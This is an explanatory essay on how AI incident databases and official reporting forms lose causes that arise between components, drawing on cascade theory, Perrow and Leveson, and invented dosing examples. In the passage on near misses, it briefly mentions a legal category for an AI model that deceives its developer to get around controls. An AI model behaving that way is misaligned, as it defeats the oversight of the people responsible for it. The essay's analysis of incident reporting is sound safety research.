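# What AI incident reports miss when failures arise between components

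## Incident records, components and cascades

An AI incident is an event in which one or more AI systems play a part in causing harm, such as an autonomous car killing a pedestrian or police arresting an innocent person because of a facial-recognition match. An incident record is the structured entry that a database or an authority keeps on one such event. It typically lists the product, the company that built it, the company that used it, the people harmed and a short account of what happened. Many AI products are now chains of models, document stores, filters and outside services run by several organisations, and some failures come from how these parts interact. A record that names one product and one harm may not capture such a failure.

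AI incident reporting is modelled on similar practices in aviation and computer security. In *When AI Systems Fail*, the Partnership on AI post that introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID), the machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor credited decades of incident-driven improvements with an eightyfold fall in aviation deaths since 1970. He hoped that builders of AI would learn in the same way. In one of his examples, an engineer working on a self-driving car looks up a case from China in which a woman was publicly shamed for jaywalking because an image-recognition system had picked up her picture on the side of a bus. The engineer then adds such images to the safety tests. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists further uses, including spotting new kinds of risk, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risk for insurance. These uses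 don't all need the same detail. An insurer can do a good deal with the number of events and the size of the losses, but the engineer needs to know what caused the recognition error.

### Who writes the records

Public incident records are mostly based on news stories. Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) collect press stories, court filings and other published documents, which they call "reports", and write one summary per event. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) put the collection at over 750 incidents, based on more than 3,000 reports. Very few people do much of this work. The AIID leaderboard credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, and all anonymous submitters together with 156.

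The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an incident monitor that uses software to select and write its entries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news aggregator supplies clusters of articles, language models decide whether each cluster describes an incident, and another model writes the title, summary and labels from three of the articles. The monitor keeps adding articles for four days. Later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a company that needs a month to work out what went wrong will probably publish too late to change the original entry.

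The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and is now an open public-interest resource, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to label AIID's reports by risk, cause, harm and severity, and doesn't collect incidents itself. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents, and systematic validation of the labels is still to come. A pilot in the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. Even accurate labels can't supply information about a component that the original article left out.

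Developers, who build or supply AI systems, and deployers, who put them to use, also write incident reports. They have logs that journalists lack, and some laws require them to report to an authority. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines. The EU's AI Act allows between 2 and 15 days for a "serious incident", depending on the harm. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most capable models, allows 15 days for a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

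Affected people also report incidents, by complaining to the deployer, the police or a newspaper. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a framework for the OECD that would let anyone submit a report. Human reporting matters even where monitoring is good. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. But an affected person knows only what the system did to them. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that the signs of an incident can be scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, so that none of them can see all the signs.

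### What counts as an incident

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an AI incident as an alleged event "where an AI system is implicated" in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. A system is implicated unless the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it, so it need not be the only cause or the main one. They count interfaces, tools, data, human operators and workflows as parts of a system, and write that the object of interest is "not always a model in isolation".

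The OECD's definition goes further. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI incident as any event or series of events in which "one or more AI systems" cause harm, "directly or indirectly", through a malfunction or how people build or use them. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. They add that an incident can arise from the interaction between two or more AI systems, including agentic systems, which carry out tasks by taking actions of their own.

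Neither definition excludes failures that arise between components. If such failures go missing, they are lost later, when somebody fills in the record. One weakness in the OECD's wording is that its clarification concerns interactions between *AI systems*, which the OECD defines as machines that infer from their input how to produce an output. A rule that forwards every positive result to the personnel department infers nothing, so it is not an AI system. Harm that runs through such a rule still counts, but only because the definition includes the word "indirectly".

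Definitions of an incident differ on whether to include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. AIID includes them as "near harm", and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also counts them as incidents. The OECD classifies them separately, as "hazards". The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm to have occurred. SB 53 also requires harm, with one exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

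AIID counts an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't. Likewise, when a built-in filter blocks a dangerous answer from a model, the event will usually leave no entry. This rule keeps the database from filling up with cases where safeguards worked as intended, but it also means that the entries can't show how often one component makes up for the faults of another.

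A record's schema is the list of its fields, with the type of value each may take, such as a date, a country from a fixed list or a paragraph of free text. A taxonomy is a set of categories for labelling records. AIID hosts several. Its *List of taxonomies* includes one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that sorts incidents by harm, and another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, that sorts them by the technology and the technical fault involved. Annotators using the second mark each label as "known" or "potential", because causes are hard to determine from published reports. A newspaper story often establishes what the harm was, but much less often which part of the system produced it. Sidhu and colleagues note that, in practice, no taxonomy covers the whole database.

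### Components, applications and cascades

Most of the vocabulary for what happens inside a system comes from *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026). The paper is about audits, in which outsiders or developers examine an AI system, but its terms also apply to incidents. A component is any part that shapes the system's behaviour, such as the model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a safety filter, a retrieval store that looks up documents or past messages, or a user's saved preferences. An application is a complete system that people use, such as a customer-service chatbot, and is made of several components.

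Whether something counts as an application or a component depends on who is describing it. For example, the provider of a content-moderation service that other companies call over the internet sees a model, some filters applied afterwards, queues for human review and layers of customisation. A company that builds the service into its own product sees one component. The provider may therefore record the service as a finished application while the customer records it as a single part, and the two will draw the boundary of "the system" in different places when they report an incident.

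Neumann and Singh call the chain of interactions between components a cascade. (Engineers also use the word in other senses, for certain stacked classifiers and for a style of project management.) Each component processes an input and passes on the result. The effects combine, so one component may amplify, dampen or cancel what another did. A cascade can end in harm even if no component fails. A propagating failure is the narrower case in which one component's failure causes the next to fail, as when a corrupted database feeds a wrong balance to a model, and the model gives the customer wrong advice. An investigator can trace a propagating failure back to the component that failed first. When no component has failed, an investigator who looks for one finds nothing or blames whichever component looks most suspicious.

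### A workplace chatbot, step by step

Neumann and Singh give a hypothetical example. A company offers its staff a mental-health support chatbot built on a language model. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A proprietary database retrieves the employee's recent messages, which concern project deadlines and late-night work. An outside text classifier then classifies this as a mental-health crisis. The company's server receives a crisis plan and passes it, with the relevant context, to an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), which writes a therapeutic reply. As a result, the employee's remark about a bad day is treated as a high-priority workplace case, with a formal report on file.

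A full account of this would need three kinds of information. Data flow is what passed from which component to which, and how it changed on the way. Control flow is when each component ran, and what condition or decision caused it to run. Mechanism identity is which component acted at each step, its version and configuration, and who controlled it. The table sets these out for the chatbot. Where the example doesn't specify something, the cell gives the question an investigator would have to answer.

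| Step | Data flow | Control flow | Mechanism identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The employee's message goes in; messages about deadlines and late work come out | Does every message trigger a search, or only some? | A proprietary database: who runs it, and how does it select messages? |
| Classification | Text goes to an outside service; one positive result comes back | Does this check run on every message? | A bought-in classifier: which vendor, version and threshold? |
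| Crisis plan | A plan goes to the company's server | The positive result opens this path | Which component holds the plan, and who wrote it? |
| Reply | Plan and context go to the model; a reply goes to the employee | The model runs after the crisis path has opened | An open-weight model: which version, with what instructions? |
| Formal report | What did the report contain, and who received it? | Did a rule file it, or a person? | Which component or office filed it? |

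The last row, which contains the harm, has the most gaps. Neumann and Singh do not explain how the report came to be filed. That is reasonable in an illustration, but in a real inquiry investigators would need to find this out first.

The classification step shows why incident records should document data flow separately. The example leaves open whether the classifier received only the employee's three-word remark or also the retrieved messages, and the employee would see no difference. If it received only the remark, an outside vendor's product classified three words as a crisis. If it also received the messages, the classification is easier to defend, but the employer has sent the employee's other messages to another company, which is a privacy problem separate from the formal report.

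Control flow shows which step determined the outcome. A negative result would have left the crisis path closed. Somebody decided that a positive result should open it, and that decision is not part of either the classifier or the language model. Mechanism identity determines who could change what. The vendor could alter how the classifier works, the employer could require a human check before any report, and an investigator would need version numbers to know whether either had already done so. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a product can change substantially and keep its name.

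With all three, one could also tell whether this was a propagating failure. If a fault made the classifier label harmless text as a crisis, the failure did propagate, and the vendor has something to repair. If the classifier flagged possible distress and erred on the side of caution, as its vendor promised, then no component malfunctioned. The harm came from combining a cautious classifier with a rule that treated its output as conclusive.

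Suppose a database entry reads "chatbot, language model, privacy harm". The entry is accurate, and it records enough to count the event among other chatbot incidents: the type of product, one technology and the class of injury. But it omits the retrieval store, the classifier and the rule that connected a positive result to the crisis path. An engineer who read the entry would probably look at the language model first. The model ran only after the rule had already sent the case down the crisis path, and it wrote a reply to fit the plan it was given, so a better model would not change the path to the formal report.

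That entry is less detailed than AIID's editors aim for. According to their guide, the description should be a paragraph of about 500 characters, which is enough to say that an employer's chatbot reportedly treated an employee's remark as a crisis after an outside classifier flagged it, and that a formal report followed. But the employee saw only the message and the reply, and later learned of a report. The classifier never appeared on the screen, so a journalist who interviewed the employee would write about a chatbot. Under the guide, editors should also leave out technical claims that their sources do not establish, which is sound practice for a public archive. The classifier would therefore reach the record only if the employer, the vendor or someone else with inside knowledge had described it in public.

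## The theoretical case that single-system records lose the cause

The employer with the mental-health chatbot might not be able to describe the classifier either, since it bought the classifier from another company. Neumann and Singh argue that this is common with AI systems, and that the usual ways of examining such systems don't handle it. They start from the non-modularity, opacity and dynamism of AI supply chains, which are the networks of components, services and organisations that together deliver an AI product.

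Non-modularity means that a combination of components can have effects that none of them has alone. Neumann and Singh borrow a cooking metaphor. A diner can pick one ingredient out of a salad, but if a blended soup tastes off, the diner can't reliably find the ingredient responsible, and the fault may lie in the combination. In software, the blending comes from loops, conditional steps, and repeated calls to the same outside service.

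Opacity means that each organisation sees little beyond its own part. Publishing a model's parameters only partly helps, because the software around the model can stay closed. *Position is Power* (2025), a paper on system prompts as a source of bias, describes a chain of organisations that can each add a system prompt to the same model but see only their own. A deployer that finds nothing wrong with its own prompt still doesn't know what other instructions the model received.

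Dynamism means that the path can change from one request to the next. For example, if a content-moderation service flags a post, the post goes to the services that handle sanctions; otherwise it is published. The path can vary even more with AI agents, because an agent may find a suitable outside service and use it for a single task, so the chain of services that produced the result may never exist again.

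Neumann and Singh then look at the chain from two viewpoints. From the viewpoint they call the component cascade, the question is what each part does to the data or to the model. They describe five types of transformation:

- Augmentative transformations add information or abilities, as when a retrieval store supplies documents.
- Behavioural transformations alter how the model processes its input, for example through a system prompt or further training.
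- End-user contextual transformations bring in details about the individual user, such as earlier conversations.
- Restrictive transformations remove or suppress material, as safety filters do.
- Presentational transformations change the format or arrangement of information, for example by fitting an answer into a template.

Several parties shape an AI system's behavior in layers. The model's developer sets basic limits, the deployer adapts the model to its business, and users add their preferences. Some layers outrank others, so a platform's rule can cancel a deployer's instruction without the deployer seeing it. After a few layers, it is hard to trace a result to any one component.

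The stakeholder cascade describes the same chain in terms of the people who control it. Typically no organisation can observe or change all the components. A developer who edits one component therefore can't predict how the edit will interact with other people's edits, or diagnose any problems that result.

Neumann and Singh conclude from this that current audits have a gap. Model audits test a model apart from the products that use it, while application audits test the complete product but mostly treat its inside as a black box. An application audit may therefore detect a harmful effect without showing that it came from a cascade or which components contributed. The argument is conceptual. Neumann and Singh cite earlier work on how performance degrades along chains of small AI models, but they don't run their own experiment.

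### From audits to incident records

Neumann and Singh write about audits, so applying their argument to incident records is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Like an application audit, a typical incident record describes what a complete product did, usually from the outside. If an auditor with time and test accounts can't tell which components produced an effect, an editor working from a newspaper story is unlikely to do better.

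Investigating an incident is harder than auditing in one way, though, and easier in another. An auditor can run the system again with another input, but an incident happened once, and if nobody kept the intermediate data, nobody can recover it. However, an auditor has to anticipate every path the system might take, while an incident took only one. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, note that the structure of a chain may become fully apparent only once it has produced its outcome. They give the example of a video service that detects a face, which triggers a call to a separate recognition service, which may trigger an alert from a third system. Several chains are possible before the event, but investigators need only the one that occurred. An incident should therefore be a good opportunity to learn how the parts interacted, as long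 as somebody has kept the information.

Whether anyone has kept the information needed to trace a failure depends on what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon, the point in a supply chain beyond which an organisation can't see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but it may know nothing about the data flows further out. When a supplier's component has a fault, customers may notice only that their own product is behaving oddly, and may struggle to work out where in the chain the problem arose. Organisations also may not know whom they will one day have to answer to, and therefore what information to keep or in what form.

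The horizon matters for incident reports because it means every report can be accurate and still omit the cause. Suppose each company in a chain checks its own component, finds that it worked as intended, and reports this truthfully. If the harm came from the combination of components, none of the reports will contain the cause. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes a related point about legal responsibility, which is that a risk may arise from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and may become apparent only once the customer uses the product. It adds that suppliers tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. Better documentation of each part doesn't solve this. Cobbe and colleagues note that existing tools for documenting individual stages of an AI system's life are of limited help when the missing information is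 about the connections between organisations.

### Older accident theory

Outside AI, safety researchers connected this kind of theory to accident reports decades ago. In the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Charles Perrow traces his theory to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which over half of the reactor core melted. He attributes the accident to four failures, three that had happened before and one in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by responding as they had been trained to.

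Perrow calls this a system accident. He expects such accidents when a system's parts interact in ways that designers can't fully anticipate and when the system is also tightly coupled, meaning it has little slack to stop trouble in one part from spreading. A university has many unplanned interactions but is loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled, but when it breaks people can usually understand why.

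He also complains about investigations. After Three Mile Island, investigators blamed the operators for cutting back the high-pressure injection, which their training had told them to do. More generally, if investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B. Nobody visits the plants that had A and B and no accident, so nobody discovers or fixes a third condition, C.

In Perrow's theory, accidents still begin with things going wrong inside components. Nancy Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that accidents can happen without this. Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they generated spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the onboard software shut down the descent engines. In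 engineering, a component fails when it doesn't do what its requirements specify. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so no component failed. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that designers can prevent whole classes of accident by simplifying a system or loosening its connections. Perrow held that some systems will have accidents whatever anyone does, partly because backup devices add complexity of their own. But backups protect against random breakdowns, and don't help when every part is working. To redesign a system the way Dulac and colleagues propose, designers have to know which connections were dangerous, and the three complain that accident analysis often settles on a single "root cause", usually a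 mechanical failure or a human error.

Leveson explains why the choice of root cause is arbitrary. An investigator works backwards from the loss and has to stop somewhere. The stopping point may be an event of a familiar kind, or the earliest event that somebody could correct, or the place where the information runs out. It may also be whatever is politically acceptable. She gives several cases from aviation in which the choice affected what people repaired:

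- In June 1972 a cargo door opened on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the passenger floor gave way, taking the control cables with it, and the pilot managed to land. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and made the door harder to force. In March 1974 a cargo door opened on another DC-10 near Paris, the floor collapsed again, and 346 people died.
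- In April 1994 an Airbus A300 of China Airlines crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. After earlier incidents, a service bulletin had offered a modification to the flight-control computers. Nobody had labelled the computer problem a "cause" of those incidents, so the bulletin recommended the change without requiring it, and the airline put it off.

The Windsor case is weaker evidence for richer records than it looks, because people already had the information. Government investigators and a subcontractor's engineers had recommended changes to the aircraft's design, but McDonnell Douglas preferred a narrower explanation. Nagoya is stronger evidence, because a missing label there lowered the priority of a repair. Leveson chose both cases to illustrate her argument, so they can't show how often this happens.

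A more general version of the same idea comes from complexity theory, which studies systems of many interacting parts, such as financial markets and insect colonies. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) applies the theory to AI and takes its definition of a complex system from a 1962 paper by Herbert Simon. Simon wrote that even someone who knows the parts of such a system and the laws of their interaction will find it "not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole". An incident record that names only the product leaves out both the parts and their interactions. However, Kolt and colleagues warn that information alone isn't enough, because regulators will still struggle to interpret the records and reports under the EU's AI Act and decide whether to act on them.

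### Two invented examples

An invented case illustrates the loss. A clinic uses an AI assistant to calculate doses of a drug, at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A retrieval store looks up the patient's weight, a summariser shortens the notes, and a model works out the dose. If a weight arrives without a unit, the model assumes kilograms. One month, the store's supplier switches from kilograms to pounds, and the summariser's supplier starts dropping units to save space. The patient weighs 70 kilograms, or 154 pounds.

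| | Summariser keeps units | Summariser drops units |
|---|---|---|
| Store gives kilograms | Model receives "70 kg"; dose 700 mg, correct | Model receives "70"; dose 700 mg, correct |
| Store gives pounds | Model receives "154 lb" and converts it; dose 700 mg, correct | Model receives "154"; dose 1,540 mg, an overdose |

Each supplier tests its change against the old version of the other's product and finds nothing wrong. Let *a* be 1 if the store gives pounds and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be 1 if the summariser drops units and 0 otherwise. The excess dose in milligrams is then 840 × *a* × *b*. Either change alone adds nothing to the dose, so the separate effects sum to zero, but the two changes together add 840 milligrams.

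Suppose the incident record allows only one cause, and someone enters "summariser error". That is defensible, because keeping the units would have prevented the overdose. The clinic fixes the summariser so that it keeps units, and the overdoses stop. But the store still sends pounds, so the problem will return if another component drops the unit. A more lasting repair would be to require every weight to be sent with its unit, or to have the model reject numbers without units. A reader would not get either idea from "summariser error". Entering "store error" instead would have the same weakness, because the summariser would still drop units.

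Splitting the blame equally wouldn't help much either, because percentages leave out how the two changes combined. Here the overdose required both changes, so the clinic can stop the harm by reversing either one. If each change had been enough to cause the overdose on its own, the clinic would have to reverse both, but "store 50%, summariser 50%" would still be a fair split.

In the other invented example, the assistant has five components: the store, the summariser, the model, a safety filter and a tool that places orders with the pharmacy. Each can pass data to any of the other four, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 directed links. In a given incident each link was either in use or not, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible patterns of interaction. A record whose only technical field is "system: dosing assistant" is identical for all of them, and adding a list of the five components would not distinguish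 them, because the list is the same every time. But the pattern can affect whether the filter catches an error. It could catch a missing unit if it checks the summary on its way to the model, but if it checks only the final answer, it receives a dose in milligrams with nothing obviously missing.

A count of a million patterns overstates the loss for most real products, because many of the patterns would make no sense and a product that runs the same steps every time has only one. The "system" field loses 20 bits, or the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, if all the patterns are equally likely. It loses none if the path never varies and the design is on file, because the product's name and version are then enough to look up the path. The count also ignores the order of the steps, how often each ran and what the data contained, so it is too low for some systems. The argument is therefore much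 stronger for agents that choose their own tools than for a fixed sequence of three steps.

### Objections

A sceptic could say that every accident has a context and that no record can hold all of it. Some of Leveson's own material supports this. In 1995 the pilot of an American Airlines 757 near Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer when he needed "ROZO", and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven possible explanations for that entry, from the pilot's haste to the absence of a worldwide standard for navigation databases, and she wants investigators to identify all of them. A database editor with 500 characters can't do that, and if every record is incomplete, incompleteness is hardly a criticism of AI incident records.

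The best reply is probably to ask for less. A record could list only which components ran during the request that caused harm and what passed between them. That list is finite, and each item could change what somebody repairs. Budgets and management pressure can go into a longer investigation. This would not fully satisfy Leveson, who counts financial pressure among the factors that a simple chain of events leaves out. The reply also leaves Perrow's point about conditions A and B unanswered. Nobody can tell from a record of one overdose, however complete, which conditions mattered in general without comparing it with similar requests that did no harm.

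Another objection is that component boundaries are a choice. *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a web article on an aviation example, observes that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part. On that view, the clinic's accident was an ordinary failure of one component, the interface between its store and its summariser, rather than an interaction accident. Neumann and Singh agree that the boundaries depend on the observer. But anyone reporting that the interface failed would still have to say which two components it joined and what went across it, and a single "system" field has no place for that.

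The objection is a bigger problem for counting incidents. If one database treats interfaces as components and another doesn't, they will classify the same overdose differently, and their totals won't be comparable.

A third reply to the theory is that a record of the application still shows the harm. This is true, as Neumann and Singh concede about application audits, and it is enough for many purposes. A regulator who learns that a dosing assistant has given three overdoses can suspend it without knowing why. Kolt and colleagues argue that when harm may spread quickly, regulators should be prepared to act on incomplete information, because waiting for a full explanation can be far worse than acting early. In such cases, an incomplete record on the first day may be more useful than a full one six months later.

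Incident records organised by application can hide that several incidents share a cause. If twelve clinics use different products built with the same faulty summariser, there may be twelve entries under different product names and nothing to connect them. A regulator could then suspend one product while the other eleven keep running with the same fault. Kolt and colleagues expect failures that stem from a shared foundation model (a general-purpose model on which many products are built) to be correlated in this way.

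### What theory leaves open

These arguments and invented examples show that a record can lose the cause, but not how often failures between components happen. The theorists disagree about frequency. Perrow writes that system accidents are rare and that component failures are vastly more frequent. By his standard, even Chernobyl and the *Challenger* space shuttle don't count as system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in both. Leveson believes that interaction accidents are becoming more common as designs grow more complex, but she infers this from the complexity and not from a count of accidents. They also define the category differently, since Perrow looks for several small failures that interact and Leveson doesn't require any failure.

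It is also unclear how tightly coupled AI supply chains are. Perrow recalls that many people feared date errors in computers would set off failures across the world at the start of 2000. There were many failures, but they stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. The same may or may not be true of AI supply chains. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have done comparatively little to document which organisations in these chains depend on which.

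## What databases and official forms ask for

In the dosing example, the clinic can only make a lasting repair if somebody records that the store sent pounds and that the summariser dropped the unit. Whether those details are recorded depends partly on whether the incident record has a place for them. Several incident records have room for more than one system, and the template that Sidhu and colleagues published in July 2026 has a separate block for each. But the records mostly lack a place to describe how one system affected another.

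### Nine schemas compared

The table below shows whether each of nine schemas lets a record name several systems and give each one a role in the incident, and whether it has fields for the links between systems, the order of events and the versions of components.

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares AIID with AIAAIC and proposes 30 fields for a common record. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues interviewed twelve practitioners before drawing up a scheme for security incidents in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which they later revised. In late 2025 ETSI, a European standards body, chose the scheme as the basis for a standard on exchanging security information.

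The MIT row is based on the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the AIAAIC row on a field list that Agarwal and Nene compiled in 2024, and the OECD row on a comparison of reporting frameworks by Sidhu and colleagues. A dash means that no such field appears in the published summaries, though the full form may include it.

| Schema | Several systems | Role of each system | Links between systems | Order of events | Component versions |
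|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID core record | Yes, in a list | No, only roles for organisations | Only in the written description | One date, plus optional notes | No |
| AIID's CSET labels | Entities and technologies involved | – | – | – | – |
| AIID's GMF labels | Technologies used | – | – | – | – |
| AIAAIC | Yes, "system name(s)" | No, only roles for organisations | Only in the written description | When it occurred | No |
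| OECD framework | Yes | Direct cause or contributing factor | Whether several systems interacted | Timeline of the incident | – |
| MIT AI Risk Repository tracker | "Alleged entities" | One label per incident: human, AI or other | – | Before or after deployment | – |
| Agarwal and Nene | Yes, "application name(s)" | No, only roles for organisations | Only in the written summary | One date, with a time if applicable | One field, for the application |
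| Bieringer and colleagues | Indirectly, through separate vulnerability entries | No | No | A date or an interval | Yes, for the model and its code |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Yes, a block for each | Main or other contributing system | Free text | Start, detection and end dates | Yes, in each block |

Complete field lists are available for AIID's core record, AIAAIC and the three proposals in the last rows. None of the five has a structured field for a link between two components, such as "the summariser passed a weight to the model". Among the fixed fields, the OECD framework's comes closest because it records whether several systems interacted. A "yes" there would mark the overdose as a case worth reading, but it wouldn't show which systems interacted or what went wrong between them.

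### What AIID's list of systems can hold

When Agarwal and Nene listed AIID's fields in 2024, a record had an ID, a title, a description, a date, and fields for the alleged deployer, the alleged developer and the parties harmed. They found no field for the application's name. The current guide by Atherton and McGregor, dated October 2026, describes a field called "implicated systems", where editors can enter several products, models, platforms or workflows.

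An AIID record could therefore list the clinic's store, summariser and dosing model if a public source named them. This would help in the case from the previous section, where twelve clinics used different products built with the same faulty summariser. If editors entered the summariser in all twelve records, its page in the database would list all twelve incidents. Editors can also mark incidents that share a mechanism as related, even if the products differ.

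The number of entries can differ from the number of systems, though, because editors following the guide pair a specific name with a general class. A record about one chatbot may list "ChatGPT", "large language models" and "chatbots". A record about a chain of three components could also have three entries, so a program that counted entries would treat the two records alike.

The entries also have no order or direction. If somebody makes fake pictures with an image generator and spreads them through a social network, editors would list both as implicated systems, and anyone can guess that the pictures went from the generator to the network. The route is harder to guess with a store, a summariser and a model, and an engineer needs it to find out where the unit went missing.

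AIID does have another kind of structured link. Each company, product or class has its own page, which lists the others that appear in the same incidents. For a company with many incidents there may be hundreds, and Atherton and McGregor warn that appearing together means only a shared incident. Editors can also record an explicit relationship between two of these pages, but it belongs to the general register of names, not to any one incident. It could record a lasting fact, such as which company owns a product, but it is the wrong place to record that a summariser once sent a model the number 154 without a unit.

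The written description in an AIID record may be enough to preserve the connection between components. The guide's pattern for a description has a slot for the mechanism, so an editor with a good source could write that the assistant reportedly calculated the dose from a weight in pounds after a summariser had removed the unit. A person who reads that record learns what happened, but finding every record with the same kind of connection is difficult.

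AIID's optional notes on chronology don't add much here. Editors use them to record delays between an event and its entry in the database, or later developments such as an investigation or a correction. They could show that a regulator stepped in three months after the overdose, but that is different from recording the order in which the store, the summariser and the model ran.

### Labels for causes and harms

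The optional taxonomies add detail, mostly about harm. CSET's labels distinguish tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm. They also distinguish harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, the labels also describe the entities and technologies involved and the circumstances. The 2022 poster *Why We Need to Know More* lists several technical fields for AIID incidents, including the AI tools and techniques used, the system's level of autonomy and a description of "AI system involved". These fields cover more than the core record does, but with a single description, the annotator again decides whether to mention the system's parts.

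The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy gets closer to causes by labeling a system's goal, its technology and its technical failure. Sidhu and colleagues give face recognition as an example of a goal, a transformer neural network (the design behind most language models) as a technology, and distributional bias, which comes from skewed data, as a technical failure. When an incident involves only one model, the three labels together give a rough explanation of what went wrong.

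The overdose doesn't fit this pattern well. An annotator could label the technology as a language model, but the model calculated correctly from the data it received. The annotator could also look for a label for missing or misread data, but that would describe the symptom. GMF labels cover kinds of technology and failure, so even an accurate set doesn't show whether the failure lay in the store, the summariser or the combination of the two.

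The MIT tracker's causal labels are broader. They record whether a human, an AI or something else was responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The clinic's store, summariser and model would probably all fall under the single label "AI". The tracker records harm in more detail, scoring each incident on ten types, and the MIT AI Risk Repository uses a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

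Agarwal and Nene propose a similarly lopsided record, with eight fields for types of harm, from physical injury to violations of human rights, and one for causes. Their categories for critical infrastructure also list causes of failure, which are misconfigured AI, errors in predictive maintenance, security vulnerabilities and human errors. An analyst could put the overdose under misconfiguration, along with a quite different failure in which a single supplier had entered a wrong setting.

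Regulators need detailed records of harm to set priorities, and public sources often establish what harm occurred. But an engineer searching these records will find cases with similar injuries much more easily than cases with similar faults in the connections between components.

### Versions and supply chains

Version numbers would have helped the clinic, because the overdoses began after two suppliers changed their products in the same month. Agarwal and Nene found no version field in either AIID or AIAAIC, and proposed one for the version of "the AI application". This field might not help the clinic, because the versions that changed were those of the store and the summariser. The dosing assistant as a whole could still be version 3.0, since the clinic hadn't altered anything.

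Their schema also allows several application names but describes the version in the singular. If a reporter listed all the components and entered "2.1" as the version, a reader wouldn't know which component was at 2.1. The reporter could enter a version for each component, but the schema doesn't define a format for that, so software that compares records might not be able to match names with versions.

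Bieringer and colleagues have much more detailed fields. A report identifies the exact version of the model, the hardware and the system prompt. Three further fields cover the supply chain:

- Data: which public datasets the developers used, and how they changed them.
- Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training): whether they come from an existing model, and how the developers adapted them.
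- Code: which software libraries and public code the developers used, with their versions.

These fields can expose a shared cause. If ten companies build products on the same poisoned dataset, ten careful reports will all list it, and someone can then warn other companies that use it. Bieringer and colleagues designed the fields partly for that purpose. The fields also record whether an incident could affect other AI systems.

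But "supply chain" has two meanings here. The three fields describe what went into making and running a model. The supply chains in the previous section also include services that pass data to each other while a product is in use. A report could name every dataset and library behind the dosing model and still omit the weight in pounds, because the store sent it when a patient needed a dose, long after the developers had finished training the model. (The overdose would fall outside this scheme anyway, since a security incident in their sense needs an attacker. An attacker who altered the units in the store would bring it inside.)

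The scheme separates incidents from vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that attackers exploit. One incident can link to several vulnerabilities, each with its own description of the affected model. In principle, an investigator could write one entry for the store and another for the summariser and attach both to the same incident. The record would then contain two parts of the explanation, but not the fact that each was harmless without the other, because the scheme links vulnerabilities to incidents and doesn't link components to each other. Another field records whether the attack targeted only the model. A "no" suggests that some other part mattered but doesn't identify it.

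Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy doesn't cover AI agents, or AI systems with several models or components. They are working on an extension, and in early 2026 they were collecting comments from another 20 experts on how to adapt the taxonomy to agents.

CSET's proposal for mandatory reporting would instead bring in existing documents such as system cards, model cards and datasheets, which developers write to describe a system, a model or a dataset. These take little work to attach and may contain versions and known limits. However, they describe the parts in general, so the summariser's model card would be the same whether or not an overdose happened that day.

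### The template with a block for each system

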